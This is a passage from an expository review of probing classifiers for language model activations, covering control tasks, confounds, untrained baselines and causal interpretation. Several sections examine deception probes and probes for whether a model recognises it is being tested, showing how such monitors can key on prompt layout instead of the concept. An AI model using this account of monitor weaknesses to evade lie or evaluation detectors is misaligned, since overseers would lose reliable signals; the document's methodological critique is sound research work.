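A control is more useful when it preserves patterns that recur across examples, such as a link between position and label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would correct a failed direct answer if copied into the direct-answer run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled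 labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot account for their scores.

### What the input already determines

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a high score means that the activations encode grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the two do not differ in terms of information.

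Because processing cannot create information, the activation $h$ carries no more information about a label $Z$ than the text $x$ does. Now suppose that no two texts produce exactly the same activation. This is a mild assumption, because an activation is a long list of numbers and an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence. There is then a function $g$ that recovers the text from the activation, and

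$$I(Z;x) \;\ge\; I(Z;h) \;\ge\; I(Z;g(h)) = I(Z;x).$$

The first and last quantities are equal, so those between them are equal too. The activation therefore carries exactly as much information about the label as the text does, whatever the model has learned.

At the extreme, the probe could be a second language model that reconstructs the prompt from the activation and then classifies whether the prompt comes from a test. It would score very well, but we would learn nothing about the first model from its score. If the input determines a label, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn to predict that label. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the activations. They also conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe available, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates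 it.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes measure how easy information is to extract as well as how much there is. They compared BERT, whose activations depend on the sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. A word's identity can be recovered from BERT's activations, so in theory BERT must carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText. BERT did better in English, where 0.23 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But it did slightly worse in six of the eleven languages, including Turkish, where 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these theoretically impossible results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. They accept that ease of extraction affects the scores and urge researchers to define it properly.

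One definition of information counts only what is usable, meaning the reduction in uncertainty that some restricted family of probes can achieve. An encrypted letter carries as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can use none of it. Decrypting the letter increases the usable information even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a model can make information about a label more usable than it was in the text, which is roughly what people hope to find when they probe. Pimentel and colleagues mention a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt at such a definition. However, the answer then depends on the family of probes, which someone has to choose.

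Another approach charges the probe for its effort. Belinkov describes a method by Voita and Titov, also from 2020, which measures the minimum description length of the labels. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version she sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_m$, the total is

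$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(z_j \mid h_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A label costs almost nothing if the probe confidently predicts it.

For 750 questions in three classes, sending the labels uncompressed takes about 1,189 bits. If the probe predicts almost perfectly after the first 50 questions, the total description length is a little over 79 bits. If it is no better than guessing until it has seen 400, the total is at least 634 bits. Both probes could finish with an accuracy near 100%, but the second had to learn much more from the labels. Random labels hardly compress unless something in the data repeats. Belinkov reports that description length revealed differences between real tasks and control tasks, which accuracy can miss.

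The most common reply is to use linear probes, which cannot reconstruct a prompt and work out an answer from it. But Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still learned most of a random tagging, and linear probes can also miss information that a more flexible probe would find. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from the activations during its reasoning. A linear probe was 31.85% accurate, while a probe that could combine activations from many tokens reached 87.98%. The same kind of probe reached only 28.24% when trained on random labels, so its higher accuracy was evidently not just due to memorisation. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations contained little information about the answer.

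### Untrained networks

Researchers can also test how much the model's learned weights contribute to the score by training the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Whatever score remains must come from the input, the architecture and the probe.

A probe can score high even on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang recount that in 2018 Zhang and Bowman found almost the same part-of-speech accuracy with untrained networks as with trained ones. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had fewer training examples. The table above shows the same thing for ELMo. With a linear probe, the random layer scores 96.3% and ELMo's second layer 96.6%, so ELMo's training on context seems to add only 0.3 points. Hewitt and Liang argue that this understates ELMo's advantage, because the probe on the random layer relies more on recognising words. On a harder task, finding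 the word that each word depends on, the random layer scored 79.9% and ELMo's first layer 89.7%.

Linear probes should be expected to score well even on random networks, because a wide layer with random weights computes many arbitrary functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They scrambled two numbers through 256 random cosine waves and fed the result to a random network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, just as it did from a trained network.

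They then probed DINOv3, an image model from Meta, for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. The probe explained 88% of the variance with the trained model and 33% with random weights, so training clearly mattered at this size. But the 33% came from a probe with a fixed penalty on large weights, which handicaps random networks. When the researchers tuned the penalty, the untrained network reached 66%. An untrained baseline is informative only if researchers fit its probe as carefully as the trained model's. Otherwise, the comparison can make the trained model look better than it is. These results are for images, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current language models.

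### Linear probes that find more than expected

Linear probes can also pick out a surprisingly wide range of features in trained language models. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose a model has one direction for whether a review is positive and another for whether the text before it mentions Alice or Bob. The four combinations then form the corners of a parallelogram. A straight line can separate the positive reviews preceded by Alice from the other three combinations, but it can't separate the two XOR classes, because each consists of two opposite corners. A linear probe for XOR should therefore fail unless the model has added a further direction.

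Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that language models tend to have such directions, even for combinations that seem useless to them. Marks thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah.

The discussion that followed produced a fairly deflationary explanation. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two features, each $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that the model encodes $a$ slightly differently depending on $b$. The activation is then

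$$h = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,w,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the directions for the two features and $w$ is a small leftover from the interference between them. The product $ab$ is $-1$ exactly when XOR is true. If $w$ points in a direction of its own, a linear probe can amplify it and read XOR, although the model never computed XOR for any purpose. Others thought that models might compute many combinations early on in case a later layer needs them. Both could be true, and some combinations are surely useful. XOR with "not", for example, is a good way to handle negation.

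The size of the effect is uncertain. One participant tested XOR with a different model, on product reviews that began with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the separate features scored above 90%, but probes for XOR reached at most 75%. That score is no evidence that the model represents XOR, because OR agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations, so a probe that detects OR would also score 75%.

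Comparison with an untrained network would not settle what such a probe has found. Random weights may produce less of this interference, or a different kind, so a probe on a trained model could beat the baseline by using a direction that is only a by-product of training. If models contain many such by-products, a linear probe's success is weaker evidence that the model specifically represents the labelled property than the probe's simplicity suggests. Shah's side of the discussion points out that by-products should at least be weaker than features the model needs, so the variance along the probe's direction may help to tell them apart.

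### A limit that all these checks share

Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed the checks that applied to it. It was linear, scored 100% on held-out questions, and did far better than chance. The three classes were meant to be deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, but each class's 250 questions came from a different benchmark. A probe trained to predict the benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because its labels were the same.

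Testing on held-out questions can't distinguish a probe that detects the type of reasoning from one that detects the benchmark, because the questions come from the same three benchmarks. Random labels can't either, because shuffling breaks the link between the activations and both properties. The real probe therefore beats the control whichever property it detects, giving high selectivity. Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. A short description length could even favour the confound, because a difference in layout is probably easier to learn than a difference in reasoning.

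In the study of written reasoning, shuffling labels only among activations at the same position worked because the researchers already suspected that position affected the probe's score, and because each position had both successes and failures. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, every question from a benchmark has the same label, so shuffling within benchmarks would change no labels.

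## Why does telling two conditions apart not show what differs between them?

To compare lying with honesty, an experimenter has to change something besides whether the model lies, such as the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins). A new prompt changes several things at once, and a probe can score 100% by detecting any one of them. That score shows that the model's activations differ between the two conditions. To conclude that the probe detects lying, the experimenter also has to know which of the changes caused the difference that the probe uses.

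### What an instruction to lie changes

Researchers often train deception probes on pairs of examples in which the model's reply is the same and only the system prompt differs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers insert a factual statement as the model's reply, once after a prompt that asks for honesty and once after a prompt that asks for dishonesty. They record an activation at each token of the reply except the last five, and train a logistic regression on these activations to predict which prompt preceded the reply. The recorded tokens include "The blue whale is the" but not "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot score well by detecting whether the statement is true.

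The honest prompts that *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) lists for this kind of training include "You are an honest AI assistant" and "Portray yourself as an honest communicator", each with a deceptive counterpart. Swapping one for the other could affect the activations in at least five ways:

- The prompts contain different words, and attention can carry traces of them to every token of the reply.
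- The model may register what the prompt asks for, whether or not it is going to comply.
- The model may adopt a character, since some of the prompts tell it to pretend or to portray someone, and a dishonest character may also differ in tone.
- The model may expect different words next. After a request for dishonesty, "smallest" becomes a more likely end to the sentence about the blue whale.
- The model may form something like an intention to deceive.

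The researcher wants the probe to detect the intention. But all five differences vary with the label, so a probe that detects any one of them can distinguish the prompts. The model does not write the reply in this experiment, so it never has to decide whether to lie.

The experiment does support one causal claim, that changing the prompt changed the activations. The experimenter chose the prompt, so no outside factor can explain the difference. But the difference is an effect of the whole prompt, and the score does not show how much each of the five routes contributed to it.

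An intention to deceive may well be among the effects, because a capable model presumably understands a request to lie. This is a reason to think that the activations carry the concept, but it would be just as good a reason without the probe's score. It does not show that the probe detects the concept, since four other differences would let it separate the conditions equally well.

Removing one cue that a probe could use can introduce another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a training set in which the system prompt supplies some information and the reply either repeats or contradicts it. Only the replies differ, so the system prompt alone does not predict the label. A probe could still succeed on this set by detecting whether the reply matches the system prompt. This is different from detecting lies, because a model that corrects a mistake in its prompt contradicts the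 prompt without lying.

The experimenter controls even less when comparing benchmark questions with user requests, because nobody alters the text. The multiple-choice layout is correlated with being a test because benchmark writers produce both, although neither causes the other.

The condition can also be a training procedure. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of honest from dishonest activations after training on wrong answers. This shows that the training reorganised the activations around that distinction, as the paper's discussion notes, but not that the model still holds the right answer and suppresses it.

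### A worked example with two features

An imaginary model with only two numbers in its activations makes the problem easy to calculate. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a test question and $-1$ for a user request. Let $f$ be $+1$ for a prompt in multiple-choice layout and $-1$ for any other prompt. Suppose that the activation is

$$h = (c,\; 3f).$$

The first entry encodes the concept perfectly, and the second encodes the layout on a scale three times as large. In the training data, every test question has the layout and no user request does. So $c$ and $f$ always agree, and the only activations are $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$.

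Many linear probes separate these two points. The maximum-margin probe is the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. If we scale the weights so that the nearest examples score exactly $+1$ and $-1$, their distance from the boundary is $1/\lVert w \rVert$, so the maximum-margin probe is the one with the shortest weight vector. Here the weights must satisfy $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, and the shortest vector that does so points in the same direction as $(1, 3)$:

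$$w = (0.1,\; 0.3), \qquad s = w \cdot h = 0.1\,c + 0.9\,f.$$

Nine tenths of the score comes from the layout. The table shows what happens to each of the four possible kinds of prompt. Only the first two kinds occur in training.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test question, multiple-choice | (1, 3) | 1 | test (right) |
| User request, ordinary layout | (−1, −3) | −1 | user request (right) |
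| Test question, ordinary layout | (1, −3) | −0.8 | user request (wrong) |
| User request, multiple-choice | (−1, 3) | 0.8 | test (wrong) |

The probe is 100% accurate on new prompts from the same sources and 0% accurate on prompts that break the pattern. A probe could still read the concept, since one with weights $(1, 0)$ would label all four kinds of prompt correctly.

Now suppose a second model has the activation $h = (0, 3f)$, which has no term for the concept. Its maximum-margin probe is $(0, 1/3)$, so the score is $f$. This probe is also 100% accurate when the concept and the layout agree and 0% accurate when they disagree. A researcher with only these results could not tell the two models apart.

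We can tell the two models apart with a crossed design, training a new probe for each model on equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt. For the first model, the maximum-margin probe is now $(1, 0)$ and classifies every prompt correctly. For the second, the activation $(0, 3)$ comes from a test question as often as from a user request, so no probe can do better than 50%.

| Activation | Original probe, $c$ and $f$ agree | Original probe, $c$ and $f$ disagree | New probe, crossed design |
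|---|---|---|---|
| $(c, 3f)$ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| $(0, 3f)$ | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the second model, a probe can reach perfect accuracy even though the concept is missing from the activations. A probe can also fail completely on altered data when the concept is present, as the first model shows. Such a failure only shows that this probe did not rely on the concept enough, not that the model lacks it.

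Using the difference of means would not have helped. On the original data it is $(2, 6)$, which points in the same direction as the maximum-margin weights and leads to the same mistakes. Marks and Tegmark's argument for it does not apply here, because the layout never varies independently of the label.

How the original probe does on altered prompts depends on the relative size of the two features. If the activation is $(c, kf)$, the score is

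$$s = \frac{c + k^2 f}{1 + k^2},$$

so the probe gets the altered prompts wrong when $k$ is greater than 1 and right when it is less than 1. With $k = 1/2$, for example, the score is $0.8c + 0.2f$. This probe passes the test on altered prompts, which it could not do if the activations carried only the layout. But a fifth of its score still comes from the layout, so passing does not show that the probe reads only the concept.

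In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, to play a game in which it tells an ally the value of a secret bit and tells a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals, and 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. The low score does not show that the model had lost or hidden the truth, because probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. Those probes also had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu concludes only that the true value was still decodable, not that separating the two labels explains the whole improvement.

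### Using a confound without needing it

The concept and the layout always agreed in the example's training data, but real data usually contain exceptions. In the first model, adding just one test question in ordinary layout solves the problem by forcing the maximum-margin probe to $(1, 0)$. Exceptions do not always help this much. In Klein's restaurant reviews, one in ten broke the pattern, but the probes for service still responded strongly to the opinion of the food.

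Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on a confound even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. Their Lemma 3.1 makes things easy for the probe by assuming the following:

- The activation splits into entries $h_c$, which change when the concept changes, and entries $h_f$, which do not.
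- A linear probe on $h_c$ alone can label every training example correctly. The "clean" probe is the one that does this with the largest margin.
- Among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, a linear probe on $h_f$ can also separate the two labels.
- The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no constant.

The maximum-margin probe on the whole activation then gives $h_f$ a weight other than zero.

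The proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the confound. Let $w$ be the clean probe's weights, $e$ a vector of length 1 that separates the labels of the nearest examples using $h_f$, and $\theta$ the angle of the tilt. The tilted score is

$$s_\theta(h) = \cos\theta\,(w \cdot h_c) + \sin\theta\,\lVert w \rVert\,(e \cdot h_f).$$

Tilting the probe doesn't change the length of its weight vector, so the tilted probe has a larger margin if its nearest examples score further from zero. The tilt changes the score of a positive example nearest to the boundary from 1 to $\cos\theta + \lVert w \rVert \beta \sin\theta$, where $\beta = e \cdot h_f$ is positive. For a small angle, the second term adds about $\lVert w \rVert \beta \theta$, which is more than the roughly $\theta^2/2$ lost from the first. The same holds for negative examples with the signs reversed. Examples further from the boundary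 already score more than 1 in magnitude, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The clean probe therefore cannot have the largest margin. In the worked example, a tilt of 0.1 radians, or less than six degrees, raises the nearest score from 1 to 1.29.

A confound can mislead a maximum-margin probe even if it separates only the examples nearest to the boundary, which are the hardest ones. Suppose that most prompts are easy, with a first entry of $5$ or $-5$, and that they include all four combinations of concept and layout equally often. A few hard prompts have a first entry of $1$ or $-1$, and among these the concept and the layout always agree. The maximum-margin probe is then $(1/3, 2/9)$. It labels every training prompt correctly, but it would get a hard prompt wrong if the concept and the layout disagreed. The probe can therefore use the layout even when the four combinations are almost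 equally common in the dataset.

The lemma does not show how much weight the confound gets, which could be too little to matter. It also applies to maximum-margin probes, while most researchers use logistic regression. When a plane can separate the data, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin probe if training continues indefinitely, but a penalty on large weights stops it short. Kumar and colleagues also prove that when the concept takes up a single entry, a maximum-margin probe uses the confound only if the confound separates the nearest examples. In the worked example, every prompt is equally near to the clean probe's boundary, so one exception was enough to stop the probe from using the confound.

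They also tested what happens when the concept is missing from the activations. In one experiment, they trained a small network to detect number words, such as "fifteen", in strings of random words. The concept they probed for was string length. All the training strings belonged to one length class, so the network had no reason to encode length. They then trained probes to predict length on several datasets, varying how often length and the presence of number words went together.

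When length and number words went together in half of the strings, and so were unrelated, the probe was about 50% accurate, as it should be if the activations do not encode length. Its accuracy rose with the correlation because the probe could use the number words instead. For example, if the two go together in 90% of strings, a probe that detects only number words will predict length with 90% accuracy.

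The researchers found the same pattern with RoBERTa, an early language model from Facebook, which they trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "never" and "nothing". In a further test where the activations did contain the concept, a probe was about 94.5% accurate without any correlation, and its accuracy still rose as the correlation increased. So a probe may score higher on one dataset than on another only because the first is more confounded.

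### Why a probe's weights are not a map

A probe's score does not show what the probe reads, and its weights can also mislead. Neuroscientists have often trained classifiers on brain recordings and treated a large weight as a sign that the corresponding part of the brain is involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why this inference can be wrong even when the classifier is as good as possible.

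Suppose that one sensor picks up a brain signal $s$ together with noise $d$ from the person's heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

$$z_1 = s + d, \qquad z_2 = d.$$

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal best, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The second sensor carries no signal, but its weight is as large as the first's because subtracting its reading cancels the noise. Someone who took the weights to show where the signal is would conclude that both sensors carry it, when it follows only that at least one does.

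A classifier can even give the larger weight to the sensor that looks useless. In another of their examples, only the first sensor's average reading differs between the two conditions, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone. The tilt that Marks and Tegmark describe in logistic regression is the same effect in language models.

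For linear classifiers, Haufe and colleagues offer a correction. They distinguish the weights, which show how to extract a signal from the readings, from the *pattern*, which shows how strongly each reading varies with the extracted signal. One can calculate the pattern $a$ by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the readings:

$$a \;\propto\; \Sigma w = \mathrm{Cov}(z,\; w \cdot z).$$

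In the heartbeat example, if the signal and the noise are independent with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern is zero for the second sensor, as it should be.

The correction made a large difference in a simulation with 64 sensors, where the researchers knew which sensors carried the signal. The weights of three versions of logistic regression correlated with the true map at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns reached at least 0.96. The misleading weights were also stable from one simulated dataset to the next, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health scores in the ABCD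 study*, which used the correction years later, reports that most earlier studies of its kind had interpreted the weights or the selected features directly.

Patterns do not remove a confound, however. For the probe with weights $(0.1, 0.3)$ in the worked example, the pattern on the original training data is $(1, 3)$, so the layout still appears to matter three times as much as the concept. The difference of means points in the same direction, and for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares it equals the pattern up to scale. The difference of means therefore gives no weight to a sensor that only measures noise, but it cannot separate two features that always occur together. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Two brain processes may occur together because the brain works that way or because the experimenter's stimuli always triggered both, and no analysis of the data can distinguish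 these cases.

Large probe weights also don't show which features a model goes on to use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into 16,384 simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using only a few features. They listed the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe's weights and the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Only 12 features were on both lists, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

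### Which causal conclusions follow from decoding

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) put these problems into a general causal framework in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. Their rules concern single features, such as one sensor's reading or, in a language model, one entry of an activation. A feature is relevant in an encoding analysis if, considered alone, it varies with the condition, and in a decoding analysis if it still helps to predict the condition once all the other features are known.

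The conclusions also depend on whether the condition comes before or after the recorded activity. In a brain study, it comes before if the experimenter shows someone a picture and then records activity, and after if the experimenter records activity and then waits to see which button the person presses. Similarly, a probe may predict which system prompt a model received, which comes before the activity, or the model's later answer, which comes after. The table gives the rules for both cases, assuming that effects do not cancel exactly and that the analysis detects every dependence.

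| Relevant in encoding? | Relevant in decoding? | Condition comes first | Condition comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | An effect of the condition | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Not tested | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | An effect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
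| No | Yes | Only provides context | Only provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

A decoding analysis alone is inconclusive about every feature, whether or not the feature helps with decoding. Two cases in which the condition $S$ comes first show why. If $S \to X_1 \leftarrow X_2$, then $X_2$ is not an effect of the condition, but knowing it helps to remove the variation in $X_1$ that the condition did not cause. The heartbeat sensor is an example, and in the table's terms it only provides context. If $S \to X_1 \to X_2$, then $X_2$ is an effect of the condition, but a classifier could ignore it because it adds nothing once $X_1$ is known.

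Both cases have counterparts in language models. The entries of an activation at one layer do not act on each other, but they can share causes in earlier layers. A probe can therefore use an entry that does not respond to the system prompt to cancel variation in one that does. If a probe is given activations from several layers, it may give no weight to a later activation that only repeats an earlier one.

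A probe's overall score is still informative when results about single features are inconclusive. If the probe predicts the system prompt better than chance on new examples, the activations as a whole depend on the prompt, and if the experimenter assigned the prompts at random, the prompt must be the cause. This is unsurprising, since the model computes its activations from the prompt. When the label records the source of a text, nobody assigned it, so the score doesn't show that the source caused the difference in activations.

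When the condition comes last, a hidden common cause can make even an encoding analysis misleading. For example, a probe might predict a model's answer from an activation that has no influence on the answer, because an earlier layer affects both. The only firm conclusions in this case are that a feature is not a cause, is not a direct cause, or only provides context.

When the experimenter sets the condition, encoding analysis gives a definite answer about the effect of the condition as a whole, but not about which part of it caused the effect. Weichwald and colleagues recorded brain activity from 18 men who were either resting or planning to reach for a target. An empty scene on a screen was the signal to rest, and two patterned balls, marking the positions of the arm and the target, were the signal to plan. By combining the two analyses, the researchers found evidence that rhythms over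 the motor areas, the visual areas or both were direct effects of the instruction. But a change over the visual areas could have come from seeing the balls rather than from planning to move. The experimenters could have separated the two by showing the same balls during rest and using another signal for when to plan.

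## Which near-perfect results came from the format or wording of the prompts?

Researchers who probe for a concept often take each class of prompts from a different dataset, so the classes differ in layout, vocabulary and subject as well as in the concept. Critics have re-examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, which type of reasoning is involved, and whether a request is harmful. They concluded that the probes relied mainly on format or wording. They have fairly good evidence of what some of the probes respond to, but weaker evidence of what the models represent. One of their main tests would have given the same result whether or not the model represented the concept.

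### Recognising a test

Nguyen and colleagues trained their main probe on questions, such as whether the model was aware that it was being evaluated, rather than on benchmarks and conversations. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". The probe was the difference-of-means direction between the two answers. Both copies had the same layout, so training was unlikely to make the probe respond to layout.

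Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. This part contains both prompts typical of tests and prompts typical of deployment. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, well above chance but far from perfect. Ranking the prompts by length gave 0.584, ranking them by the number of special characters gave 0.598, and using a random direction gave 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than just exploiting spurious correlations.

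The baselines show that neither length nor the number of special characters can produce an AUROC of 0.816 on these prompts by itself, but a probe could still use lettered options, formal wording, subject matter or several cues together. Counting special characters is also a crude way to measure layout, since a line of computer code can contain as many as a multiple-choice question. When Nguyen and colleagues read the prompts with the most extreme scores, they found that the test-like ones often had more structured or formatted elements. Some maths questions from deployment datasets also scored as tests because they resembled benchmark problems.

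They then ran the probe on four datasets from deception research, and it classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests. They suggested that models may recognise these evaluations as artificial. If the probe responds partly to structure, some of these percentages may reflect only how structured the prompts are.

Devbunova examined the role of layout directly, using probes trained in the more usual way on benchmark questions and user requests. The prompts cover all four combinations of two factors, whether a prompt comes from a test and whether it has a benchmark's layout. Ordinary benchmark questions are tests with that layout, and ShareGPT prompts are user requests without it. For user requests with the layout, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. For tests without the layout, Devbunova took the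 first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a dataset for testing whether models can reason about conversations.

The standard probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. A second, "paired" probe was trained on all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe labelled the prompts as tests at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

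| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark layout | Three benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual layout | First lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual layout | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark layout | ShareGPT, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently relies on layout. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as tests, and the figure hardly varied between layers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in a formal academic style but kept their layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so tone does not explain the result. Some multiple-choice rewrites accidentally included the answer, but removing these answers raised the share labelled as tests from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so they do not explain it either.

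It is less clear that the probe made a mistake. A request rewritten with four lettered options looks like a test question to anyone who does not know where it came from, and a model trying to recognise tests would probably mistake it for one too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* asked a range of models whether Devbunova's prompts were tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, was right about more than 90% of the benchmark questions and almost none of the rewritten requests. Its overall AUROC was 0.491. So the standard probe and the model's own answers both go wrong on the rewritten requests. The probe might be reading the layout itself or a judgement that the model bases on the layout, and these prompts cannot separate the two.

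The paired probe may not solve this problem, although Devbunova writes that it "successfully learns the underlying concept". Each of the four groups of prompts has its own source. All the user requests, rewritten or not, come from ShareGPT, and none of the tests do. A probe could therefore get almost all the labels right by recognising the kinds of things people ask about in ShareGPT. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so testing on them would not reveal this.

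Cover's count suggests that the task could be easy, because the prompts come from only four sources. If the activations from each source form a tight cluster, a linear probe with 4,096 weights can probably learn any grouping of the four clusters. It might do just as well on a meaningless grouping that puts benchmark questions and casual user requests on one side and the remaining prompts on the other. Training a probe on that grouping would be a simple control. If it also scored close to 100%, the paired probe's score would be weak evidence that the model represents tests.

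The MuTual result is another reason for doubt. MuTual tests reasoning about a whole dialogue, and the first line alone is just something a person might say, with hardly any sign of a test. The paired probe still labelled every one of these first lines a test at layer 24, so it probably recognised lines of dialogue. The models' own answers add to the doubt, since the best model had an AUROC of only 0.622 on the four groups. The activations may contain knowledge about tests that the models cannot express, but a simpler explanation is that the probe identifies sources.

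Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. This is the closest the study comes to a transfer test, and the paired probe failed it if "test" means any prompt from a benchmark. But a real user could easily send a blunt request for help with a crime, so a model might reasonably not recognise such a request as a test. Devbunova concludes only that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors, and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

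Other studies that kept layout out of the training data, as Nguyen and colleagues did, report scores much lower than 100%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used Nguyen and colleagues' method to train probes on ten Gemma models and tested them on Devbunova's four groups. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75. The average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60, so choosing the best layer accounts for some of the apparent success.

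*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a real user or an AI evaluator. The difference between the mean activations for the two versions gave a direction, which the paper tested on real conversations and on prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, though it fell below 0.5 at several layers. This is modest evidence that models treat benchmark prompts somewhat like prompts that mention an evaluator. However, because the test prompts came from two different sources, part of the score could come from a difference in style that happens to lie along the same direction.

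Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's score for each MASK prompt with how much awareness of being tested the model's output showed. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with random directions. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no awareness, which left very little to predict.

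*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a logistic regression probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when the same block of text was added to every prompt, such as an instruction to reply in a certain format or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. The paper concludes that the added text damages the model's answer and not its internal representation. But the result doesn't rule out that the probe relies on format or wording, because the original wording stayed in place, along with any cues it contained. A fixed addition may also shift all the probe's scores by a similar amount, which would leave the AUROC unchanged.

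### Types of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues set out to show that their probe's perfect score was misleading. They took deductive questions from LogiQA 2.0, which poses logic problems about a short passage, and inductive questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The abductive questions came from αNLI, in which the model picks the hypothesis that best explains two observations. LogiQA and ARC questions have four options, but αNLI questions have two.

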